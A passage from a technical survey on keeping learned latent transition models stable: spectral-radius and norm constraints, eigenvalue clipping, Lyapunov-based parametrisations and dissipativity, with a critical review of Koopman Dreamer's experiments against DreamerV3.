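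Accuracy doesn't require contraction either, at least over short horizons. In *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, Bhand and Joshi (2026) trained latent models of a pendulum and measured how far pairs of latent states moved apart over 20 steps under the same actions. At the 95th percentile, the distance grew by a factor of about 1.7 to 2.5, depending on the training setting, yet the mean squared prediction error after 20 steps was around 0.0001. Growth by a factor of 1.74 over 20 steps is less than 3% per step, and when one-step errors are tiny, the rollout ends before that growth matters. In the recursion, too, a κ slightly above 1 with a small ε gives a lower error bound than a κ below 1 with a large ε until the horizon gets long.

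### What contraction costs in memory

The factor κ^k in the term κ^k·e_0 shrinks an error in the starting state. It also shrinks correct information about the start, because the transition contracts all differences between starting states. After 64 steps, at most 0.95^64 ≈ 0.04 of any initial difference is left at κ = 0.95, and at most about 0.0003 at κ = 0.881.

Suppose a robot sees a cup on its left or right and then turns away. The latent state must keep track of which side the cup was on until the robot turns back, because the actions in between don't reveal it. With κ = 0.95 and an initial difference of 1 between the latent states for the two cases, at most 0.04 of that difference remains after 64 steps, while one-step errors of 0.01 can accumulate to 0.19. The error can therefore be larger than the remaining difference. A model with κ = 1 can keep the full difference of 1, with an accumulated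 error of up to 0.64.

κ determines both how far errors can accumulate and how long the model retains an initial difference. The error limit is 1/(1 − κ) times the one-step error ε, and an initial difference fades to about a third in roughly 1/(1 − κ) steps. At κ = 0.95, the accumulated error can reach 20 times the one-step error, and the memory lasts about 20 steps. Retaining half of a difference over 64 steps takes κ ≈ 0.989, which raises the limit to 93 times the one-step error. Since raising κ lengthens the memory but also raises the error limit, the only way to improve both is to lower ε.

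How much this hurts depends on where the information comes from. Actions enter at every step, and the model can rebuild much of the state from them. A controller that replans from fresh observations needs to remember the state only until the next observation arrives. But in the drone experiments of Li and colleagues, the most contractive version was not the best. A radius of 0.849 gave the lowest error in the latent state, 0.881 gave the lowest errors in the predicted sensor readings and velocity, and 0.943 predicted the goal's relative position and the reward best. The goal's relative position is the kind of quantity a model has to remember. The latent errors of the six versions are also hard to compare, because each version learned its own latent coordinates and a strongly contracting model makes all its latent states similar.

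Asadi and colleagues found that an intermediate cap on a model's weights also gave the highest reward on two control tasks, a cart-pole and a pendulum. They trained neural transition models for each task under different caps, trained policies inside each model, and tested the policies on the actual task.

### Modes with radius exactly 1

A mode whose eigenvalue has absolute value 1 does not decay, and some quantities need this. The position of a stationary object should stay constant, which requires an eigenvalue of 1, and an undamped oscillation requires a pair of complex eigenvalues on the unit circle. The strict Lyapunov inequality can't certify such modes because it requires V to decrease at every step, whereas if Av = λv with |λ| = 1, then V(Av) = V(v). They can still satisfy the weaker condition that AᵀPA − P is negative semidefinite, meaning that V never increases. According to *Linear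 quadratic Lyapunov theory*, this condition guarantees bounded trajectories and allows eigenvalues on the unit circle only in 1 × 1 Jordan blocks, so no mode on the circle may drive another mode with the same eigenvalue.

A cart that rolls without friction, a simple mechanical system, breaks that condition. Its state is a position and a velocity, and with a time step of 0.02 seconds its transition is [[1, 0.02], [0, 1]]. Both eigenvalues are 1, yet a cart moving at 1 metre per second travels 1.28 metres in 64 steps and keeps going, so a spectral radius of 1 doesn't guarantee that the state stays bounded. Errors can grow faster, with the square of the horizon. If the model's velocity is off by an additional 0.01 at every step, the position error is about 0.4 after 64 steps and 1.6 after 128. The linear growth in the table, 0.64 at κ = 1, requires a weighted length that no step increases, and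 no such length exists for this matrix.

Rotations and constant modes do have such a length, so they keep their memory, and their errors grow at most linearly. However, they are not input-to-state stable, because a constant push, however small, eventually moves a mode with eigenvalue 1 arbitrarily far. They also have no safety margin, because an arbitrarily small change in a weight can put the eigenvalue outside the unit circle.

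## Ways to build the constraint into a learned transition

Ordinary fitting does not guarantee that the transition matrix A is stable. *Identification of Stable Models in Subspace Identification by Using Regularization* (Van Gestel, Suykens and colleagues, 2001) points out that a matrix fitted to finitely many data points can be unstable even when the true linear system is stable. The loosest remedy discourages unstable matrices without ruling them out, while the strictest leaves the optimiser only two numbers to choose for each pair of latent coordinates.

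### Penalties

A penalty adds a term to the prediction loss, for example

μ·max(0, ρ(A) − 0.95)²

The penalty is zero until the spectral radius passes 0.95, and the weight μ sets how steeply it rises after that. If a larger radius fits the data better, training settles where the gain in accuracy balances the penalty, which can be at a radius above 1. The penalty therefore does not guarantee that the final matrix is stable.

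Its gradient can also become very large. Let v be the eigenvector of the largest eigenvalue λ and w the matching left eigenvector, for which wᵀA = λwᵀ. The derivative of λ with respect to the entry of A in row i and column j is then wᵢvⱼ/(wᵀv). For [[0.9, 10], [0, 0.8]], this derivative is 1 for the upper left entry and 100 for the lower left one, and the lower left derivative tends to infinity as the two eigenvalues merge. A penalty on the norm avoids this problem because its gradient, uvᵀ, always has norm 1. Here u and v are the left and right unit singular vectors for the largest singular value. With n latent coordinates, computing the eigenvalues takes on the order of n³ operations per update, while estimating the norm takes on the order of n².

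Van Gestel and colleagues add a penalty c·tr(AWAᵀ) to the least-squares fit of the transition matrix A, where W is a weighting matrix. If the columns of X and Y hold the current and next states, the closed-form solution is A = YXᵀ(XXᵀ + cW)⁻¹. When W is positive definite, a large enough c always makes A stable, because A shrinks to zero as c grows. But the penalty also shrinks modes that were already stable.

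*SMORE* (2026), which learns latent models of physical fields that change over time, uses a Lyapunov-guided penalty to deal with rapidly growing rollouts and badly conditioned gradients. Both problems come from a spectral radius above 1. If the radius is 1.1, a 100-step rollout multiplies one mode by nearly 14,000, and the gradient of a loss on that rollout grows with it. A hard constraint on the radius prevents this growth from the first update onward.

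### Early methods for linear systems

Optimising over exactly the stable matrices is hard because the set is not convex, so the standard tools of convex optimisation do not apply. For example, [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] and its transpose both have spectral radius 0.5, but their average, [[0.5, 1], [1, 0.5]], has an eigenvalue of 1.5. The set is also neither open nor closed, so an unstable matrix may have no nearest stable one (Gillis, Karow and Sharma, 2018, *Approximating the nearest stable discrete-time system*).

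Boots, Gordon and Siddiqi (2007), in *A Constraint Generation Approach to Learning Stable Linear Dynamical Systems*, replace the problem with a convex approximation. They begin with the unconstrained fit. If it is unstable, they rule it out by adding the linear constraint uᵀAv ≤ 1, where u and v are the singular vectors for the current fit's largest singular value, and solve again. Enough such constraints would force the largest singular value down to 1, but the procedure tests stability after every round and stops at the first stable matrix.

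Gillis and colleagues found a formula that covers the stable set exactly:

A = S⁻¹OCS

Here S is positive definite, O is orthogonal, and C is symmetric with eigenvalues between 0 and 1. Every Schur stable A has this form because its norm is below 1 under some weighted vector norm. SAS⁻¹ therefore has norm below 1 for some positive definite S, and the polar decomposition splits it into an orthogonal factor O and a positive semidefinite factor C. Capping the eigenvalues of C at 0.95 caps the spectral radius of A at 0.95. After each gradient step, the algorithm moves the three factors back into their allowed sets, for instance by clamping the eigenvalues of C. It finds only local optima, so the result depends on the starting point.

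Mamakoukas, Xherija and Murphey (2020), in *Memory-Efficient Learning of Stable Linear Dynamical Systems for Prediction and Control*, fitted the same three factors directly to data and trained the action matrix B along with them. The memory needed by their method, SOC, grows as n², while that needed by constraint generation grows as n⁴. At 150 dimensions, SOC used about 5 megabytes and constraint generation used 3.78 gigabytes.

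Their results also show how much a model can amplify a state even when its spectral radius is capped. For a video of steam in 80 dimensions, all three methods they compared returned a matrix of radius 1, but the norm was 1.05 for constraint generation, 2.03 for SOC and 4.64 for a weighted least-squares method. The weighted model can therefore stretch a state almost fivefold in one step. The constraint-generation model, which can barely amplify a state, fitted worst. Its error was 25% above that of unconstrained least squares, against 6% for SOC and 11% for the weighted method. On a fountain video in 80 dimensions, SOC's error was 169% above least squares, though neither of the other methods found a stable solution.

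### Clipping eigenvalues after the fit

Guo, Han and Ravichandar (2024), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Spectral Clipping*, leave the fitting alone and repair its result.

1. Fit A by ordinary least squares and factor it as MΛM⁻¹, with the eigenvalues on the diagonal of Λ and the eigenvectors in the columns of M.
2. Replace every eigenvalue λ with |λ| ≥ 1 by (1 − ε)·λ/|λ|, which keeps its angle and changes only its size.
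3. Multiply the factors back together with the same M.

The repair takes one eigendecomposition, about n³ operations, and no iterations. It happens after training, so no gradients pass through it. In a model with actions, Guo and colleagues clip A and keep the least-squares B. Any positive ε makes the result Schur stable. Most of their experiments use ε = 0, which keeps the spectral radius at or below 1. They note that this guarantees boundedness only if no mode on the unit circle drives another with the same eigenvalue.

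They tested clipping on demonstrations of a simulated robot hand with 23 degrees of freedom. A Koopman model with roughly 750 latent coordinates produced the hand's trajectory, and a simple controller tracked it. The table gives each method's success rate, and the computing time in seconds for the last two.

| Task | Least squares | SOC | Clipping | Time, SOC | Time, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
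| Turn a pen | 69.5% | 52.7% | 75.6% | 7,309 | 0.4 |
| Open a door | 75.3% | 0% | 76.6% | 6 | 0.4 |
| Hammer a nail | 55.5% | 0% | 94.0% | 193 | 0.8 |
| Move an object | 96.0% | 48.6% | 93.8% | 6,608 | 0.8 |
| Hammer, shortened demonstrations | 3.3% | 0% | 90.7% | 3,470 | 0.4 |
| Move, some failed demonstrations | 9.6% | 0% | 94.4% | 4,565 | 0.9 |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence for clipping. With failed demonstrations in the data, the least-squares fit had 52 of its 759 eigenvalues outside the unit circle, and correcting those 52 raised success from under 10% to 94%. On clean data for the same task, least squares did slightly better without the correction.

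The margin ε strongly affects performance. At ε = 0.01, success fell to 12% on the door task and 25% on the hammer task but rose to 83% on the pen task. A mode clipped to 0.99 loses 63% of its amplitude over 100 steps, the length of most of these tasks, and holding a hammer steady requires modes that persist. The margin also helped when there was little data. On a robot arm with torque inputs, a model fitted to 100 samples had an average hand-position error of 6.9 centimetres at ε = 0 and 1.9 at ε = 0.01, compared with 2.3 for SOC. With 3,000 samples, clipping at ε = 0 matched SOC at 1.6 centimetres. Guo and colleagues state that their guarantee applies to the open-loop predictor and does not make the closed loop stable.

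Clipping also leaves transient growth in place. The matrix [[0.9, 10], [0, 0.9]] from the section on the spectral radius amplifies a disturbance 39-fold, but it has no eigenvalue to clip, so the procedure does nothing to it. An unstable relative, A = [[1.1, 10], [0, 0.9]], has the eigenvectors (1, 0) and (−50, 1). Clipping 1.1 to 1 gives

[[1, 5], [0, 0.9]]

From the latent state (0, 1), the first coordinate after k steps is 50·(1 − 0.9^k), which reaches 33 after ten steps and keeps rising toward 50. With ε = 0.05, the clipped matrix [[0.95, 2.5], [0, 0.9]] is Schur stable, but the first coordinate still rises to 13 before it decays.

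The upper right entry has also changed, from 10 to 5, although the only fault was an eigenvalue 10% too large. Lowering the upper left entry from 1.1 to 1 would have produced the same eigenvalues while changing the matrix a fiftieth as much. Guo and colleagues attribute their good accuracy to keeping the eigenvectors unchanged, which preserves the geometry of the motion. This explanation is sound when the eigenvectors point in clearly different directions, but when they are nearly parallel, a small correction to one eigenvalue can change one-step predictions a great deal.

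### A formula for every Schur stable matrix

Fan and colleagues need neither a projection nor a repair. They take any 2n × 2n matrix L, any n × n matrix R and a small positive ε, form M = LLᵀ + εI, and cut M into four n × n blocks. The transition is

A = 2(M₁₁ + M₂₂ + R − Rᵀ)⁻¹M₂₁

Every choice of L and R gives a Schur stable A. To see why, let E be half the bracketed expression, F = M₂₁ and H = M₂₂. Then A = E⁻¹F and M₁₁ = E + Eᵀ − H.

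1. M is positive definite, and therefore so is M₁₁ − FᵀH⁻¹F, its Schur complement.
2. The matrix (E − H)ᵀH⁻¹(E − H) is positive semidefinite. Expanding it shows that EᵀH⁻¹E exceeds E + Eᵀ − H, which is M₁₁, by a positive semidefinite matrix.
3. Hence EᵀH⁻¹E − FᵀH⁻¹F is positive definite. With F = EA and P = EᵀH⁻¹E, this expression equals P − AᵀPA, so P satisfies the Lyapunov inequality.

The formula can also produce every Schur stable matrix. Given such an A and a P that certifies its stability, setting M₁₁ = M₂₂ = P, M₂₁ = PA and R = 0 makes the formula return A. Multiplying M by a constant does not change A, so the εI term does not exclude any Schur stable matrix.

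An ordinary optimiser can work on L and R directly, and automatic differentiation carries gradients through the matrix inverse. The method needs 5n² parameters for a matrix of n² entries, and each update requires a linear solve that takes on the order of n³ operations. Some stable matrices are still harder to reach than others. For any P that certifies the 39-fold amplifier as stable, the largest eigenvalue must be at least about 1,500 times the smallest, so L must move far from a typical initial value.

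Fan and colleagues also derive a version of the error limit ε/(1 − κ) that replaces κ with ρ(A) and multiplies the result by a factor C. This factor is the largest value of ‖A^j‖/ρ(A)^j over all j. They state that C is always finite, but for the 39-fold amplifier the ratio grows in proportion to j. The bound becomes valid if ρ(A) is replaced throughout with any number between ρ(A) and 1.

A second formula in the same work constrains the model less, which may be more useful for control. It makes the pair (A, B) stabilisable, meaning that some gain K makes A + BK Schur stable, though A itself may be unstable. Feedback can alter only the directions in which actions push the latent state, so the formula leaves the part of A along those directions free and takes the rest from a Schur stable matrix of the kind above. A cart-pole model built this way can predict that a tilted pole falls. The formula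 assumes that the dynamics become linear after a learned change of coordinates and a preliminary feedback, which not every system allows.

### Norm caps

A formula that covers every Schur stable matrix can produce matrices that amplify a latent state before it decays. Switching between such matrices can also make the state keep growing. If a model alternates between [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] and its transpose, a state can grow about 4.5-fold every two steps, although each matrix has spectral radius 0.5. Matrices with Euclidean operator norm below 1 all shrink a state's Euclidean length, so no sequence of them can make it longer.

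Spectral normalisation is the cheapest way to impose such a cap. The optimiser trains an unconstrained matrix X, and the model uses

A = X·min(1, c/σ)

where c is the cap and σ estimates the norm of X. The estimate comes from power iteration, which keeps two unit vectors u and v, updates v to Xᵀu and u to Xv with both rescaled to length 1, and sets σ = uᵀXv. One round costs about 2n² operations. Because X changes little between updates, implementations usually store u and v and run a single round each time. Gradients treat the two vectors as constants, which makes the gradient of σ equal to uvᵀ. The estimate never exceeds the true norm, so the transition can break its cap slightly until u and v catch up.

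The rescaling shrinks every direction, including those that already satisfy the constraint. With c = 0.95, it divides the 39-fold amplifier by about 10.6. Both eigenvalues drop from 0.9 to 0.085, and the model retains almost nothing of its previous state after one step.

Capping each singular value separately avoids this. *∂CBDs* (2026), a framework for training block diagrams of control systems by gradient descent, writes the transition as UΣVᵀ, with U and V orthogonal and Σ diagonal. A sigmoid keeps each diagonal entry of Σ below the cap. U and V are products of Householder reflections, matrices of the form I − 2xxᵀ/|x|², so they stay orthogonal for any nonzero vectors x. The optimiser can therefore train without constraints on the parameters, which number about as many as the matrix's entries. The stated aim is a spectral radius below 1, but the construction keeps the norm below 1, which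 is a stronger condition. In its test on the Van der Pol oscillator, every learned eigenvalue stayed inside the unit circle.

### The exponential of a damped rotation

A third route to a norm below 1 starts from continuous time. Dadwal, in *Provably Stable Neural Dynamics via Koopman Operator Certificates*, takes the transition to be the matrix exponential exp(G) of

G = −D + W

where D is symmetric positive definite and W is skew-symmetric, so that Wᵀ = −W. Applying exp(G) once is the same as following the differential equation dz/dt = Gz for one unit of time. Along that path the squared length changes at the rate

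d|z|²/dt = 2zᵀGz = −2zᵀDz + 2zᵀWz

The last term is zero because zᵀWz equals its own transpose, which is −zᵀWz, so W rotates the latent state and only D damps it. If d is the smallest eigenvalue of D, the rate of change of |z|² is at most −2d|z|², so one step multiplies |z|² by at most exp(−2d). Thus |z|² is a Lyapunov function, and the norm of exp(G) is at most exp(−d).

The optimiser can store D as LLᵀ plus a small multiple of the identity, and W as a matrix minus its transpose. Standard libraries compute the exponential and its gradient in O(n³) operations per update. The formula produces only matrices that shrink the state continuously during the step, so it excludes some matrices with a norm below 1.

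Dadwal tested the model on four systems: the Duffing oscillator (a mass on a nonlinear spring), an unstable node whose growth saturates, the chaotic Lorenz system, and the viscous Burgers equation, a one-dimensional model of fluid flow. The certified model's predictions stayed bounded, as the proof guarantees for any data, where unconstrained baselines diverged. Two of these systems never come to rest near a stable point, whereas a strictly stable latent model without inputs converges to a single state. Dadwal includes a theorem on what such a model cannot represent exactly. A further result extends the certificate to the original state as a form of input-to-state stability, provided the encoder and decoder stretch or shrink distances by no more than fixed factors.

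An earlier design, *Learning Noise-Robust Stable Koopman Operator for Control with Hankel DMD* (2024), uses a diagonal D and then applies a learned change of coordinates. Requiring D to be diagonal loses no generality, since a rotation can diagonalize any symmetric D. But a general change of coordinates allows transient growth again, by a factor of up to its condition number. The design also allows zeros on the diagonal of D, so some modes may never decay.

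*Input-to-State Stable Bundle Koopman Neural ODEs for Learning Controlled Dynamics* (2026) uses a small network to compute G from a description of the environment, such as the friction under a ground vehicle. Every G shrinks or preserves the same Euclidean length, so switching between road surfaces cannot cause growth. The damping term in G is −½QᵀQ for a free matrix Q. This term need not damp every direction, and Q = 0 leaves a pure rotation. Adding a small positive multiple of the identity to QᵀQ would guarantee decay. The model also adds a neural correction to the linear part, which the formula for G does not bound.

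### Rotation and scaling in Koopman Dreamer

The strictest design here is the linear core that Li and colleagues built into Dreamer. The model splits its latent state into a deterministic vector h, which carries memory, and a set of discrete random variables s. It groups the coordinates of h into pairs, and at each step the core turns pair i through an angle θᵢ and scales it by a radius ρᵢ:

ρᵢ·[[cos θᵢ, −sin θᵢ], [sin θᵢ, cos θᵢ]]

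ρᵢ = ρmin + (ρmax − ρmin)·sigmoid(αᵢ)

θᵢ = π·tanh(ωᵢ)

The optimiser trains αᵢ and ωᵢ without constraints. The resulting matrix A is normal, so its norm equals its spectral radius and cannot exceed ρmax. On the benchmark control tasks, Li and colleagues restrict each pair's radius to 0.85–0.95, so a pair keeps between 7% and 44% of an initial difference over the 16 steps of a Dreamer rollout. The lower limit prevents the difference from decaying too quickly. The sigmoid's slope is at most a quarter, so with this range a unit change in αᵢ moves the radius by no more than 0.025. A core with 512 coordinates has 512 parameters, whereas a full matrix has 262,144, and applying the core takes time proportional to n.

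The core is only one of four terms in the full transition:

h' = clip(Ah + Ba + β·W₀[(W₁h) ⊙ (W₂a)] + Cs)

- Ba is the direct effect of the action a.
- The bracketed term multiplies a few learned combinations of h by combinations of a, coordinate by coordinate (⊙), so that the effect of an action can depend on the state. W₀ maps the result back to the size of h, and β sets its strength.
- Cs feeds in the random variables. During training the model infers s from the current observation, and in imagination it has to predict s from h.
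- The clip is the scaled tanh, c·tanh(x/c), applied to each coordinate.

Li and colleagues prove that a gap between two rollouts with the same actions grows by a factor of at most ρ(A) + L per step, plus added errors, where L measures how strongly the bracketed term responds to h. If ρ(A) is 0.95, this guarantees contraction only when L stays below 0.05, which the design does not enforce. A training penalty limits B and C, but it leaves out W₀, W₁ and W₂, the only weights in the list that can add to the growth factor. A gap in h also changes the prediction of the random variables s, which feed back into h. The proof includes this effect in the added errors.

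Because the formula already fixes the radius, the four training losses can all be used to improve accuracy. The first compares single-step predictions with targets corrected by observations. The second and third compare whole rollouts with such targets, one with the inferred s supplied at each step and the other without it. The fourth decodes imagined states back into sensor readings. The next section covers how much the design gained in practice.

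### What each set leaves out

Four 2 × 2 matrices separate the constructions. All four are Schur stable.

| Matrix | Formula of Fan and colleagues | Norm below 1 | Exponential of −D + W | Rotation and scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 × a rotation by 30° | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| [[0.9, 0.1], [0, 0.9]] | yes | yes | yes | no |
| [[0.9, 0], [0, −0.9]] | yes | yes | no | no |
| [[0.9, 10], [0, 0.9]] | yes | no | no | no |

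The second matrix's eigenvectors merge into one, which never happens in a rotation-scaling block. The third flips the sign of one coordinate at every step, which no continuous motion in the plane can do without passing through zero. The fourth is the 39-fold amplifier.

These exclusions are less restrictive than they seem if the encoder trains along with the transition. The encoder can learn the earlier rescaling by 1,000, after which the norm cap and the exponential both allow the fourth matrix. It can also add a coordinate so that two sign flips combine into a half turn. The amplification then happens in the encoder and decoder, which the constraint on A does not affect. A frozen encoder, such as a pretrained vision network, can make neither adjustment, so a norm cap can noticeably reduce accuracy.

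### Limits on the effect of inputs

All of these constraints act on A and leave B free. A model with a perfectly contracting A and a B a thousand times too large still has bounded rollouts, and its predictions are useless. Dissipativity is a stronger condition that covers both matrices. It requires a storage function V of the latent state, which plays the part of stored energy, and limits how fast V can rise in terms of the action a and an output y = Cz + Da:

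V(z') − V(z) ≤ yᵀQy + 2yᵀNa + aᵀRa

Engineers choose Q (negative semidefinite), N and R to express the property they want. With Q = −I/γ, N = 0 and R = γI, summing the inequality over a rollout gives

Σ|y|² ≤ γ²·Σ|a|² + γ·V(z₀)

so γ bounds how far the model can amplify its inputs. For the one-dimensional model z' = 0.9z + ba with y = z, the smallest possible γ is 10·|b|. A limit of γ = 5 therefore forces |b| down to 0.5, unless the model also decays faster.

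For a linear model and V(z) = zᵀPz, dissipativity becomes a single matrix inequality in A, B, C, D and P. One diagonal block of its strict version contains the Lyapunov inequality, so A is Schur stable. The other diagonal block limits BᵀPB, which measures how much storage an action can add in one step.

Xu, Sivaranjani and Gupta (2025), in *Learning Neural Koopman Operators with Dissipativity Guarantees*, impose the inequality after training, because constraints during training take a lot of computation and can bias the model in ways that are hard to control. They first fit an ordinary Koopman model. Then they fix the encoder and decoder and look for the smallest change to the four matrices that satisfies the inequality. They solve for the products PA and PB instead of A and B, which makes the inequality linear, so a convex solver can find the change and no gradients have to pass through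 the constraint.

For a Duffing oscillator, the first model, with 50 latent coordinates, fitted well but was not dissipative. The correction changed B by 0.003 in Frobenius norm and the other matrices by about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or less. The corrected model fitted slightly worse near the resting point and about as well elsewhere. A model's predictions can therefore look right even when it violates dissipativity on the input side, and here a small change to B removed the violation.

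Xu and colleagues also give conditions under which the real system inherits the property, provided the state stays at least a chosen distance from the origin. To check these conditions, they evaluated the model on a grid of 500 × 500 points. At 500 values per coordinate, a cart-pole's four state variables would require more than 60 billion points. The conditions include the reconstruction error and the output error, but not the one-step error of the latent transition. Such a term appears necessary, because V has to change along the real trajectory as it does along the model's.

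## What constrained models achieve in experiments

Koopman Dreamer has the strictest constraint of the designs above, a linear core of rotations whose growth rate cannot exceed a fixed limit. Li and colleagues tested it inside a complete reinforcement-learning agent against DreamerV3, whose recurrent core it replaces, in simulations of nine standard control tasks and drone navigation.

### Nine control tasks

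The nine tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated mechanisms and robots that researchers use to compare controllers. The agents receive positions and velocities instead of camera images, train for 500,000 steps, and can score up to 1,000 points per episode.

| Task | DreamerV3 | Koopman Dreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 131.7 | 292.3 |
| Cartpole | 856.0 | 873.3 |
| Cheetah | 596.3 | 692.8 |
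| Hopper Stand | 650.4 | 859.1 |
| Reacher | 961.8 | 979.0 |
| Reacher Hard | 948.6 | 987.0 |
| Walker Stand | 957.2 | 982.4 |
| Walker Walk | 881.0 | 942.3 |
| Walker Run | 655.5 | 572.0 |

Koopman Dreamer beat DreamerV3 on eight tasks, and on six of them it also beat the five agents in the comparison that learn without a world model. Its average score was 798, against 738 for DreamerV3. About two-thirds of that gain came from Acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint, and Hopper Stand, in which a one-legged robot has to stay upright. On several of the other tasks, both agents score above 940, which leaves little room for improvement.

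Li and colleagues trained only their own agent and took the other scores from published learning curves. Their table does not report the variation between training runs, which can be large. Sonigra and Kumar (2026) trained DreamerV3 themselves for *Dreaming Smoothly and Sample Efficiently with Gradient Penalized Latent Dynamics*, typically with five random seeds per task. On Hopper Stand, the standard deviation between their seeds was 156 points, so the 209-point gain in Li and colleagues' table is not much larger than ordinary variation. On Walker Run, their DreamerV3 averaged 459 after a million steps, compared with 656 after half as many steps in the published curves. Two training set-ups for the same algorithm can therefore differ by about as much as the largest gain in Li and colleagues' table.

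Koopman Dreamer also differs from DreamerV3 in more than its core, since it trains with several additional losses on its latent predictions. A higher score could come from the cap on the radius, the linear structure or those losses.

### Prediction errors over 64 steps

Li and colleagues also tested each world model's predictions by giving it 32 steps of observations and having it predict the next 64 from the recorded actions alone. Averaged over those 64 steps and the nine tasks, Koopman Dreamer's mean squared error was 89% lower in the deterministic latent state, 23% lower in the decoded positions and velocities, and 21% lower in the reward.

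The 89% figure is the least informative because the two models' latent errors are in different units. Making a trained encoder's output three times smaller, and adjusting the decoder and transition to match, leaves every decoded prediction unchanged but cuts the squared latent error by a factor of nine. That is almost the whole difference between the two models (0.0379 against 0.0040). The data don't fix this scale, so training can settle on any value. Dividing the error by the variance of the latent states would correct for a uniform rescaling, but a model could still shrink some coordinates and enlarge others. The decoded quantities have fixed physical meanings, so Li and colleagues rightly treat them as the stronger evidence.

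Koopman Dreamer's advantage over DreamerV3 in decoded observations also shrinks with the horizon. It is 23% on average over the rollout but 13% at step 64. If the cap helped mainly by stopping errors from compounding, one would expect the gap to widen. It may narrow because both models' predictions are by then so far from the real trajectory that their errors stop growing. For the reward, Koopman Dreamer's average error at step 64 was slightly higher than DreamerV3's (1.26 against 1.19), although it was lower on eight of the nine tasks, so its error on the ninth must have been very large.

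### Drone navigation

In the second experiment, a simulated drone had to reach a target on a 50-metre map with 120 cylindrical obstacles. It received laser range readings, its own velocity and the target's relative position, and chose a velocity ten times per second for at most 50 seconds. Li and colleagues tested one trained network per method in three forests, with four targets per forest and 20 starting conditions per target, for a total of 240 episodes per method. Koopman Dreamer succeeded in 73.8% of episodes, DreamerV3 in 53.8%, and D4PG, an agent without a world model, in 15.8%.

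The gap of 20 percentage points is more than four standard errors wide with 240 episodes per method, so chance variation between episodes does not explain it. Variation between training runs could, because the comparison used only one network per method. The result therefore shows only that one Koopman Dreamer network flies better than one DreamerV3 network. Koopman Dreamer had a lower mean return (total reward per episode) than DreamerV3, 162 against 169, but a higher median, 196 against 182. DreamerV3's episodes lasted almost twice as long on average.

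Koopman Dreamer also predicted modestly better here. At step 64, its error was 0.0160 against 0.0181 for the full observation and 0.0017 against 0.0030 for the drone's velocity.

### How large the radius should be

The six versions of the drone model from the section on the Lyapunov argument all had a lower limit of 0.75 on the radius, and their upper limits ranged from 0.90 to 1.20. The table gives the largest learned radius and the squared latent error after 64 steps for each of four versions.

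| Upper limit | Learned radius | Latent error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.849 | 0.0140 |
| 0.95 | 0.881 | 0.0233 |
| 1.05 | 0.943 | 0.0518 |
| 1.20 | 1.026 | 2.2675 |

The smallest radius gave the lowest latent error, but intermediate radii gave the best decoded predictions, as that section described. The errors in the latent column also have the problem of units.

The jump in the last row is too big for units alone to explain, and the decoded observations and laser readings deteriorated too. Theory predicts a jump of roughly this size. If the one-step errors are equal, the accumulated error after 64 steps can reach 17 times the one-step error at a radius of 0.943 and 160 times at 1.026. The square of the ratio between these two figures is 88, and the measured squared error rose 44-fold. The agreement is only rough because the calculation ignores the part of the transition in which actions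 multiply the state.

The engineer's choice of limits appears to have set the "learned" radius much more than the data did. In all six runs, the largest radius ended between 61% and 66% of the way from the lower limit to the upper one. In the main drone run, the radii began at 60% of the way and the largest ended at 65%. Training will not find a good radius under this parametrisation, so an engineer has to sweep the limits and compare decoded errors and control performance, as Li and colleagues recommend.

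### Removing one component at a time

To separate the effects of the design's components, Li and colleagues trained versions of the drone agent that each lacked one component and flew each version for 80 episodes in a single forest. The last column gives the median squared difference between consecutive actions in successful flights.

| Version | Success | Collisions | Mean return | Change between actions |
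|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 71.2% | 15.0% | 163.8 | 0.97 |
| No cap on the radius | 72.5% | 16.2% | 130.3 | 4.00 |
| No slowly updated training targets | 68.8% | 28.7% | 143.2 | 1.06 |
| No action-state product | 8.8% | 56.2% | 15.6 | 0.52 |

Without the cap, the drone reached its target about as often (58 flights, against 57 with the cap), but its mean return was 20.4% lower and its actions were about four times as jerky. On hardware, abrupt commands wear out motors and disturb the vehicle. The 95% confidence intervals for the two returns overlap (141 to 185 with the cap, 108 to 152 without). They cover only variation between episodes, not between training runs, because each version is again a single trained network.

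Removing the cap hurt prediction much more than navigation. At step 64, the uncapped version's velocity error was four times that of the full model, and its error in the full observation was 0.0228, worse than DreamerV3's 0.0181. Yet it succeeded in 72.5% of its flights, while DreamerV3 succeeded in 53.8% of flights over the three forests. The two rates come from different sets of forests, so they are not strictly comparable. Even so, the cap does not seem to be why Koopman Dreamer succeeds more often than DreamerV3.

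A likely reason is that the policy trains on rollouts of only 15 steps. The error bound implies that a growth rate slightly above 1 matters little over so short a horizon. The 64-step test exposes a defect that rarely affects the policy. An agent that plans 64 steps ahead could depend on the cap far more, but Li and colleagues did not test one.

Navigation needed the product of state and action, which the cap on the radius does not constrain. Success fell to 8.8% without this term.

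### Penalising a steep latent map

A hard cap works for a linear core, but most world models have nonlinear transitions, with no single matrix to constrain. One softer option is to penalise the transition's sensitivity to its input during training. The Jacobian J is the matrix that describes this sensitivity, meaning how a small change in a network's input changes its output at a given state. For a linear transition, J is A.

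Sonigra and Kumar start from the idea that neighbouring states of a robot should have similar futures. In a model with finitely many states, one can enforce this by penalising the difference between the predictions at neighbouring states, divided by the distance between them. As the neighbours move closer, each such ratio tends to |Ju|, where u is the unit vector that points from one state to the other. Averaging |Ju|² over all directions gives

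average of |Ju|² = ‖J‖_F²/d

Here ‖J‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries of J, and d is the number of input coordinates. Penalising ‖J‖_F² therefore penalises the average sensitivity over all directions.

They added this penalty to DreamerV3, whose latent state, like Koopman Dreamer's, consists of a memory vector and a set of discrete random variables. The penalty applies to the network that infers the variables' probabilities from the memory and an encoded observation. Computing the Jacobian J in full would be slow, so the program estimates its size. For each variable, it gives every probability a random sign, +1 or −1, sums the signed probabilities, and takes the gradient of the sum. On average, the gradient's squared length equals the squared size of that variable's Jacobian. The penalty's weight starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.05 after 100,000 updates, because the smoothness assumption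 helps most while data are scarce.

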